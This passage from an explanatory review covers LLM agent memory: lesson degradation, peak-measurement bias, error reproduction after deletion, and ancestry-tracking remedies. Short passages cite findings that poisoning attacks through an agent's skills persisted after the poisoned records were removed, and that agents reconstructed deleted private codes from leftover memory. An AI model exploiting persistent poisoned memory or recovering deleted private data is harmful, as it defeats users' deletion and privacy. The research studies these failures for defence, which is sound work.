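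Some memory systems already avoid full rewrites. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) introduced ACE, the method that puts its instructions into every prompt. To preserve earlier knowledge, ACE is designed to make small changes to a list of separate items. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026), a study of memory in deployed agents, supports this concern about full rewrites. But even with small changes, ACE's success rate on AppWorld with GPT-5.4-mini ended 50 points below its peak.

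### Four models in charge of their own memory

A better model with more freedom might avoid the problem. Zhang and colleagues gave four models the agent program OpenCode, the largest reasoning budget available for each, and permission to inspect, revise and delete anything in the store. They tested each model on 50 puzzles at several points, up to 400 steps. The table gives the number solved.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 steps | End compared with no memory |
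|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 39 | 40 | 34 | −5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 | 29 | 24 | +4 |
| GLM 5.2 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14 | 20 | 9 | −5 |

GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below their no-memory scores, GLM 5.2 returned exactly to its no-memory score, and Claude Sonnet 5 stayed above its own, but none of the four end results is clearly different from no memory. With 50 independent puzzles, the standard error of a difference between two scores can be as large as 10 points, or five puzzles. Testing on the same 50 puzzles each time removes some of this error, but if a single run's score varies by about four points, as GPT-5.4's did, the difference still has a standard error of nearly six points.

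All four models' scores fell from their peaks, by 12, 10, 22 and 22 points. Measuring from the peak tends to exaggerate the decline, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high by chance. Suppose an agent's true success rate never changes, and an experimenter measures it at eight checkpoints and again at the end, each time with a standard deviation of four points. The highest of the eight scores will be about six points too high on average, so the agent will appear to decline by that much. The 22-point falls for GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are too large for this explanation. The smaller falls for GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 could combine a small real decline with a peak that was too high by chance.

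The same bias affects a comparison of seven published memory methods, including ACE. Zhang and colleagues report that every method declined from its peak in at least one setting, but a fall from the peak can never be negative, so almost any noisy series will show one. With Claude Sonnet 5 on the shopping tasks in WebShop, all seven methods fell by less than eight points. ACE fell 50 points on AppWorld, far more than chance would produce.

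An experimenter can avoid the bias by choosing in advance which checkpoints to compare, or by finding the peak in one set of runs and measuring the fall in another. One of the study's ALFWorld experiments starts from lessons that were not selected for their score. GPT-5.4 wrote ten lessons from 768 successful trajectories, and the much smaller GPT-5-nano then rewrote them 200 times, reading six more successful trajectories each time. An agent based on Qwen3.5-27B solved 41 of 48 test tasks with the original lessons, 22 with the final version, and 19 without memory. This decline is real, but it may be partly due to GPT-5-nano's weakness.

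### Is a long prompt to blame?

Models can do worse when their prompts get very long, and a growing memory makes prompts longer. Zhang and colleagues tested this by padding the prompt with random puzzles. When the added puzzles came without solutions, lengthening the prompt from about 99,000 to about 790,000 tokens lowered GPT-5.4's success rate from 28.2% to 24.6% and GPT-5.5's from 44.2% to 42.0%. With solutions included, both models' success rates fell by about two points. The researchers conclude that length isn't the cause.

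The test is inconclusive because it starts with 99,000 tokens of irrelevant puzzles already in place. GPT-5.4 solved 38.6% of the test puzzles without this padding. If the two experiments otherwise match, its score fell by about ten points over those first 99,000 tokens, and the comparison omits this drop.

The lessons themselves are better evidence against prompt length as the main cause. In a run of the 19-puzzle experiment, the store held a single sentence after ten passes, which described how to find the largest frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. The agent then had to solve a puzzle whose solution was to erase every object of one colour. Its code was correct on all ten test grids without memory, but with that one sentence in memory it followed the frame procedure, returned empty grids and got none of them right.

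Zhang and colleagues also used GEPA, which automatically searches for better prompts, to counter the effects of a degraded memory. The success rate rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The prompt GEPA selected includes an instruction to treat any lesson "only as a tentative hint, not a correct rule". So part of the damage came from the agent following bad lessons too closely. This resembles experience-following, except that the agent follows a written rule instead of a past attempt.

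### How correct solutions become bad lessons

Zhang and colleagues identify three ways in which consolidation goes wrong: misgrouping, overgeneralizing and overfitting.

Misgrouping means writing one lesson from tasks that don't belong together. In one forced run, a lesson about objects inside a frame also included steps for finding an object of the same shape outside the frame and marking the centre of its match. Finding matching shapes comes from a different family, and no puzzle in the pool combined these steps. The models can tell the families apart when they have time. In the automatic mode, the agent's buffer held solved puzzles from all six families only after it had seen 568 puzzles. In the forced mode, the agent had to write lessons from the start.

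How tasks are grouped also explains some of the differences between ways of consolidating. On ALFWorld, lessons worked better when the model wrote them separately for each type of task than when it wrote them from all types at once. In a streamed run, batches of mixed tasks led to worse lessons than batches of a single type.

Overgeneralizing removes the conditions under which a lesson applies. After the 200 rewrites on ALFWorld, 21 of the 38 lessons began by telling the agent to light up its target with a desk lamp. This helps in tasks that require examining an object under a lamp, which made up 8 of the 48 test tasks, but is pointless in the rest. The lamp advice had also replaced useful distinctions. An earlier version explained that the agent can cool an object with the fridge without putting it inside, but none of the final lessons did.

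In ExpeL, the method that keeps a running list of rules, a rule can keep its votes even after edits have removed its useful content. The top rule in one run began as specific advice about examining one object with the help of another. After many edits, it had become advice to prioritize actions that advance the current subgoal, which any agent would do anyway. Each edit had added a vote and none had reset the count, so the rule had 99 votes. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* describes a different measure of support, which counts how many times the agent has independently derived the same lesson and preserves the count when lessons merge.

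A lesson can also mislead an agent by being too vague. From 128 perfect shopping trajectories on WebShop, GPT-5.4-mini wrote eight procedures. The eighth told the agent to go to the next page of results if it saw no plausible match, without saying when to stop. Zhang and colleagues removed this procedure, left the other seven unchanged and ran the same 50 tasks again. An agent based on GPT-5.4-mini solved 14 tasks instead of 7, and one based on GPT-5-mini solved 23 instead of 18. Both agents went to the next page less than half as often. Each result comes from one run, so the exact gains are uncertain, but the drop in page turning is large and is consistent with removing that instruction.

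Overfitting is the opposite of overgeneralizing. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly gave the model puzzles from a single family, it still solved those exact puzzles but failed on simple variations. ACE produced similarly narrow lessons on ALFWorld. One was to put a heated mug straight into the cabinet, although tasks of that type also use countertops, shelves and other destinations.

### Raw trajectories as a control

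A comparison with a memory-off run shows whether lessons help, but not whether writing them was worthwhile. To test this, Zhang and colleagues propose a control in which the agent reads the trajectories from which the lessons were written. The table compares the success rates, in per cent, of this control and three methods that write and update lessons.

| Benchmark | Model | No memory | All trajectories | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
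|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 54 | 90 | 79 | 65 | 58 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 52 | 81 | 60 | 48 | 50 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5-mini | 14 | 23 | 13 | 19 | 8 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

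On ALFWorld, the trajectories did better than every kind of lesson, usually by a wide margin. In four repeats with GPT-5.4-mini, they averaged 91.1%, while ACE, the best of the three methods, averaged 75.3%. For most of these agents, consolidation discarded information that would have helped.

The results on AppWorld are less clear. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE scored eight points higher than a control that gave the agent all the trajectories, and four points higher than the best of five controls that gave it only some of them. With Qwen3.5-27B, a variant of ACE that received the correct verdict on each attempt scored 76%, three points above the best control. The highest of six control scores is probably partly luck, so comparing ACE with it somewhat understates ACE's advantage. Still, these leads amount to only three to eight tasks out of 100, which could be chance. On WebShop with GPT-5-mini,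 Agent Workflow Memory also earned a higher average reward than the control with all the trajectories (59 compared with 53 on a scale of 0 to 100), but a control with 32 randomly selected trajectories earned 63.

To save space, a model had summarized each trajectory in these tests before the agent read it, so even the control contained abstractions. But each summary came from one trajectory and was never rewritten. The results are therefore evidence against merging and rewriting lessons, and weaker evidence about summarizing an attempt once.

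Lessons can also be useful alongside the records. On ARC-AGI Stream, Zhang and colleagues tested stores that agents had built in the automatic mode, using only the lessons, only the solved puzzles, or both. With the lessons alone, agents never beat the success rate they had without memory. The solved puzzles alone produced nearly all of the gain, and adding the lessons raised the success rate by a few more points at all four checkpoints. However, agents that could keep and delete puzzles but never write lessons did at least as well as agents with both puzzles and lessons.

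## How a deleted error can return through the records it shaped

The attempts that a false rule shaped stay in memory after the rule is deleted, which allows the error reproduction that Wang and colleagues describe. Error reproduction differs from the damage that repeated rewriting does to good lessons because the fault passes through the agent's own actions.

Suppose an agent in ALFWorld has stored the rule "search the cabinets and drawers for the microwave." The rule is bad because the description of the room already lists the microwave. On a task to heat a mug, the agent reads the rule, opens three cabinets and two drawers, then goes to the microwave and finishes the task. The agent stores the attempt as a success. A developer then deletes the rule. Later, a model compares the mug attempt with a few others like it. They all begin with a search of the cabinets, so the model writes a new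 rule, "check the cabinets and drawers before heating an object." In a kitchen with more cabinets, the agent follows the new rule and runs out of steps.

A filter that accepts only successful attempts would not have prevented this, because the mug attempt succeeded. Failed attempts can lead to false rules too. In a run of 200 tasks, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 its failed code alongside its successful code, expecting it to remove bad lessons. Instead, it turned recurring patterns in the failed code into new lessons. Two of the five entries in the final list were versions of the same fictional rule.

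### Copies that outlast the original

Deletion can also fail because other entries may already contain the error. In *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a model wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation, and deleting a turn leaves the memories derived from it in place. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which 80% of the attacks that worked through an agent's skills still worked after the original poisoned records were removed.

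Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether an agent could recover deleted information from the records that remained. They gave an agent a private code for each of 200 invented users, built a summary of its memory, deleted the message with the code, and asked for the code. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, produced it in 136 cases, while matched agents that had never seen the codes produced none. A test of reproduction could use the same control. The high rate is not surprising, since the summary repeated the message word for word. But in another experiment, only the parts of each code remained, in separate records, along with a public rule for joining them, and three models still reconstructed between 62% and 99% of the codes. An agent may therefore still be able to reconstruct a deleted error when a search for its exact text finds nothing.

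Erasing every mention of an error from an agent's memory can immediately improve its performance. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an agent whose memory file said that it could not stack blocks reliably by placing them and should throw them instead. When the researchers erased this belief throughout the file, the agent built significantly taller towers. Testing whether the belief comes back would require letting the edited agent write to its file again.

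### Recording which rules shaped an attempt

To trace an error through deleted rules, the memory system has to record which rules each new rule came from. In Wang and colleagues' scheme, every stored rule has a permanent identifier. When the agent attempts a task, the system labels the trajectory with the identifiers of all stored rules in the prompt. When a model writes a new rule from several trajectories, the system lists all the identifiers on those trajectories as the new rule's parents. The identifiers remain after the rules are deleted, so the new rule about cabinets would still list the deleted one as its parent.

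A rule counts as a parent if it was in the prompt, whether or not the agent followed it. This can make bad ancestry look very common. If the model writes a rule from five attempts, each with five different rules in the prompt, the new rule has 25 parents. Even if only 10% of stored rules are bad, the chance that at least one parent is bad is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

The records also have to be nearly complete. *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses links of this kind to withdraw everything derived from a deleted or outdated item, then rebuilds what it can from the material that is still valid. Six existing memory systems left between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items available to the agent. With complete links, *MEMOREPAIR* leaves none by design. But removing 1% of the links left 17.7% of the affected items available, and removing 5% left 61.8%, because one missing link can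 hide everything derived through it. These figures are about what one would expect if each item depended on a chain of 19 links, since 0.99¹⁹ is roughly 0.83.

Withdrawing all descendants of a deleted record can also remove items that are hard to rebuild. After deletions in a set of tool-use tasks, Zhao and colleagues could rebuild only 22.4% of the items they considered for repair. Few developers could try this approach at present. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes most ancestry records as static logs that deletion cannot use. It finds the least work on preserving ancestry when a model condenses its records, which is the step that matters for whether errors are reproduced in new records.

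### The chance of writing and storing another bad rule

Wang and colleagues flag a rule if the agent succeeds less often on tasks where it retrieves the rule than on other tasks. They then divide one synthesis, meaning one occasion on which a model writes a rule, into three probabilities:

- q is the chance that the input has at least one flagged parent.
- α is the chance that, given such an input, the new rule also earns a flag.
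- η is the chance that, given both, the new rule enters the store.

The chance that a synthesis produces and stores a flagged rule with a flagged parent is the product qαη. With q = 0.4, α = 0.5 and η = 0.9, it is

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.18.

Flagged rules enter the store at least this often, because a model can also write a bad rule from an input with no flagged parent. If it does so for 20% of those inputs, and the store accepts the resulting rules at the same rate, they add 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.108, for a total of 0.288.

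A different repair reduces each factor. Leaving out attempts made under flagged rules reduces q, better writing reduces α, and a filter on new rules reduces η. In the example, a filter that cut η from 0.9 to 0.3 would cut the product from 0.18 to 0.06.

Wang and colleagues stress that α is neither a causal effect nor a growth rate. If the model wrote flagged rules half the time whether or not the parents were flagged, α would still be 0.5, but flagged parents would have no effect. The number of flagged rules can also fall while α is 0.5. Suppose the model writes ten rules per round at the rates above, which adds about 2.9 flagged rules. If the developer deletes four flagged rules per round, the total falls.

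### Guidance that the agent throws away

If stored rules keep spreading errors, one remedy is not to store rules. Wang and colleagues built a memory called Anti-Persistence, which keeps only trajectories and their outcomes. Before each task, the agent either reads past attempts as they are or has a model write temporary guidance from them. This guidance, which the agent discards after the task, can describe useful action patterns, an overall strategy, or mistakes to avoid.

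The program chooses among these four options by their results on similar tasks. Each option's score is

r̂ + c√(ln N / n),

where r̂ is its average reward, less a small penalty for the extra model call, N is the number of similar tasks consulted, n is the number on which the agent used that option, and c sets the size of the bonus for options it has seldom tried. In the constructed egg-heating example, the agent had used warnings on two of ten similar tasks. They averaged 0.85 before a penalty of 0.20, and the bonus was 0.54, for a score of 1.19. The next best option, an overall strategy, scored 0.84, so the agent wrote warnings.

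An error can still reproduce after the guidance containing it is discarded. If temporary guidance leads the agent to search the cabinets, the stored trajectory still includes that search, and the next guidance may recommend it again. The ancestry records would not show this, because only stored rules have identifiers. In a fresh run, then, q is zero and α is undefined, no matter how often an error returns.

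### Did more memory make the agents worse?

Wang and colleagues compared this design with three others on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using three models. In each of ten rounds, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on held-out tasks (134 in ALFWorld, 100 in WebShop and 60 in ScienceWorld). They gave each design the same training tasks and ran everything with three random seeds. The table shows success rates (%) after the tenth round, averaged over the three benchmarks. The memory-off agent is ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting and keeps nothing between tasks.

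| What the agent stores | Llama-4-Scout | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Gemma-4-31B-it | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (memory off) | 24.0 | 44.5 | 53.4 | 40.6 |
| Trajectories | 35.6 | 59.6 | 65.2 | 53.5 |
| Abstractions | 33.0 | 52.3 | 61.6 | 49.0 |
| Both | 25.3 | 55.1 | 67.6 | 49.3 |
| Trajectories, with guidance discarded after use | 43.9 | 67.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |

Every kind of memory in the table beat the memory-off average of 40.6% by more than eight points, although Wang and colleagues titled their paper *More Memory, Worse Agents*. Agents that stored only trajectories or only abstractions did better than the memory-off agent in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, and those that stored both did better in eight.

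The title is true in a narrower sense, since adding abstractions to a store of trajectories lowered the average score from 53.5% to 49.3%, with drops in seven of the nine combinations. But the effect varied by model. Llama lost ten points and ended barely above its score with memory off, whereas Gemma gained more than two points.

Something besides wrong advice seems to have contributed to Llama's worst result. With both trajectories and abstractions in memory, it solved 7.2% of the ScienceWorld tasks, compared with 9.4% without memory. It made only 1.15 model calls per task, compared with 5.25 with trajectories alone, so it seems to have stopped almost at once. A false rule about when a task is finished could cause that, but so could a prompt that confused the model. Stopping early doesn't fully explain the low score, because with abstractions alone Llama made 1.33 calls per task and solved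 18.9%.

Anti-Persistence had the highest average and beat the store of trajectories in all nine combinations, but its advantage depended more on the settings for some tasks than for others. With Qwen, Wang and colleagues tried eight alternative settings, changing how many past attempts the agent retrieved, how many past results it consulted, or how quickly old results lost weight. On ALFWorld, all eight scored between 86.0% and 92.0%, above the 84.4% for stored trajectories. On WebShop, all eight scored between 44.7% and 50.0%, below the 50.7% for stored trajectories, and only the default settings beat it, at 54.0%. If the researchers chose those defaults after seeing results on the same held-out tasks, the average of 59.9% is somewhat too high.

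### Keeping the guidance instead of discarding it

A more direct test of stored abstractions compared two versions of the same method. Both wrote guidance for the current task, but one then discarded it and the other kept it for later tasks. The table gives their success rates in per cent, alongside the rates with memory off.

| Model | Benchmark | Memory off | Guidance kept | Guidance discarded | Gain from discarding |
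|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | ALFWorld | 29.3 | 26.7 | 54.7 | +28.0 |
| Llama-4-Scout | WebShop | 33.3 | 34.0 | 46.3 | +12.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 70.4 | 92.7 | 96.0 | +3.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 36.0 | 47.3 | 54.0 | +6.7 |

All four gains are at least three standard errors, although the standard errors are only rough estimates because they come from three seeds. For Llama, keeping the guidance removed nearly all the benefit of memory.

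The gains are good evidence against storing this guidance but weaker evidence of reproduction, because discarding it changes several things at once. On later tasks, the agent can no longer retrieve guidance that a model wrote for a different task, and the prompt has more room for trajectories. The only change that concerns reproduction is that stored guidance no longer shapes the attempts from which the model writes new guidance.

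Another experiment with Qwen on WebShop suggests that the other changes could account for the loss. GPT-5.5 screened the skills that an agent had written, and Wang and colleagues added the approved ones to Anti-Persistence as a fixed layer of memory. The success rate fell 12 points, from 56.0% to 44.0%, compared with a loss of 6.7 points from keeping guidance with the same model and benchmark. The loss was bigger even though the added layer never changed and so could not fill up with rewritten errors. The approved skills may still have shaped attempts from which the agent later wrote temporary guidance, so the experiment doesn't rule out reproduction. But it shows that screened skills can do harm without any new rule entering the store.

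The same screening raised the success rate from 38.7% to 46.0% for an agent that stored only abstractions. Fewer bad rules entered its store, which corresponds to a lower η, but the agent would also have benefited just from reading better rules.

To measure the immediate effect of a rule's content, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write pairs of skills for AppWorld, one correct and one incorrect version of the same procedure. Qwen attempted 30 tasks under each condition and solved 23% without skills, 40% with the correct ones and 20% with the incorrect ones. With the incorrect skills, its success rate was 20 points lower than with the correct ones, but it solved only about one task fewer than with no skills. Most of the damage therefore came from lacking good information, as with the planted records in the coding cases. The experiment covers only the first step of reproduction, from a rule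 to an attempt, because the researchers did not have a model write new rules from the attempts.

The usual alternative to discarding everything is pruning. AutoRefine, a method that regularly deletes its least useful skills, has produced results compatible with errors returning after deletion. With Llama and Qwen, Wang and colleagues' version of it beat the plain store of abstractions in one combination of model and benchmark, tied in one and did worse in four. But it also retrieved and wrote its skills differently, which could also have affected these results. In addition, AutoRefine may never delete bad skills that the agent uses often, because it scores a skill by multiplying its success rate by ln(1 + n), where n is the number of times the agent has used it. A skill with 30 successes in 100 uses scores about the same as one with three successes in three.

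### Flagged parents and flagged descendants

The only evidence on how a rule's ancestry relates to its quality comes from Wang and colleagues' audit of logged runs. They flagged a rule if at least three held-out tasks retrieved it and the success rate on those tasks was at least five percentage points lower than on the other tasks. In most of the six combinations of model and benchmark, new rules with at least one flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than new rules with none. The largest gap was 55 percentage points, for Llama on ALFWorld.

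Reproduction would produce this pattern, but so would differences in task difficulty. For example, an agent might solve 80% of cleaning tasks and 20% of heating tasks, with rules that have no effect. It retrieves heating rules only on heating tasks, so those rules get flagged and cleaning rules don't. The model writes new heating rules from heating attempts, so the parents of the new rules are older heating rules. Flagged parents therefore almost always have flagged descendants, and the gap approaches 100 points even though no error passes from one rule to another.

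The flags are also unreliable for rules that the agent seldom retrieves. If the agent solves half of all tasks, a harmless rule that it retrieves on three tasks has a 50% chance of being flagged, because two failures are enough. Such errors would usually hide a real link between parents and descendants rather than create a false one. But a parent and its descendant often appear in the prompt for the same held-out tasks, so the same chance failures can flag both and make them look linked.

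Wang and colleagues present the audit as descriptive and acknowledge that they had not checked its totals against the original event logs. They give no group sizes, so a gap of 55 points could rest on hundreds of rules or on a handful. The audit also covers only rules that entered the store, so it cannot separate α from η. Together with the experiments on stored guidance, the audit makes reproduction plausible, but it does not establish that a deleted error came back or how often that happens.

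### Planting a rule, deleting it and counting its return

An experimenter could test this with the microwave rule. One agent starts a stream of tasks with the bad rule in its store. A second agent, with the same model and tasks, starts with a harmless rule of similar length about something else, much as Saleh and colleagues matched each agent with one that never saw the code. After 100 tasks, the experimenter deletes every abstraction from both stores, including the planted rules, but leaves the trajectories. The stores then differ only in their trajectories, and any rule that appears afterwards must be new.

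The model then resumes writing rules. Someone who doesn't know which stream a rule came from reads it and decides whether it tells the agent to search the cabinets for the microwave. Unlike a flag based on later success, this judgment doesn't depend on how difficult the tasks are. Suppose the bad advice returns in 30 of 100 streams that began with it and appears in 12 of 100 that did not. The deleted rule then accounts for 18 of the 30 returns, since the model would have made the mistake unprompted in the other 12.

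A smaller version would test only the step from attempts to rules. The experimenter collects attempts at the same tasks with and without the bad rule in the prompt, has the model write many lessons from each set, and counts how often the fault appears in them. The difference between the two rates is the causal effect that α does not measure.

To test whether an error eventually dies out, the experimenter could delete each returned rule after another 100 tasks and count again. The same test would work for Anti-Persistence. The experimenter would put the bad advice in the agent's temporary guidance for the first 100 tasks, then look for it in the guidance the model writes afterwards. If it returns as often as it does with stored rules, discarding guidance prevents the agent from reusing the advice directly but doesn't prevent the model from writing it again.
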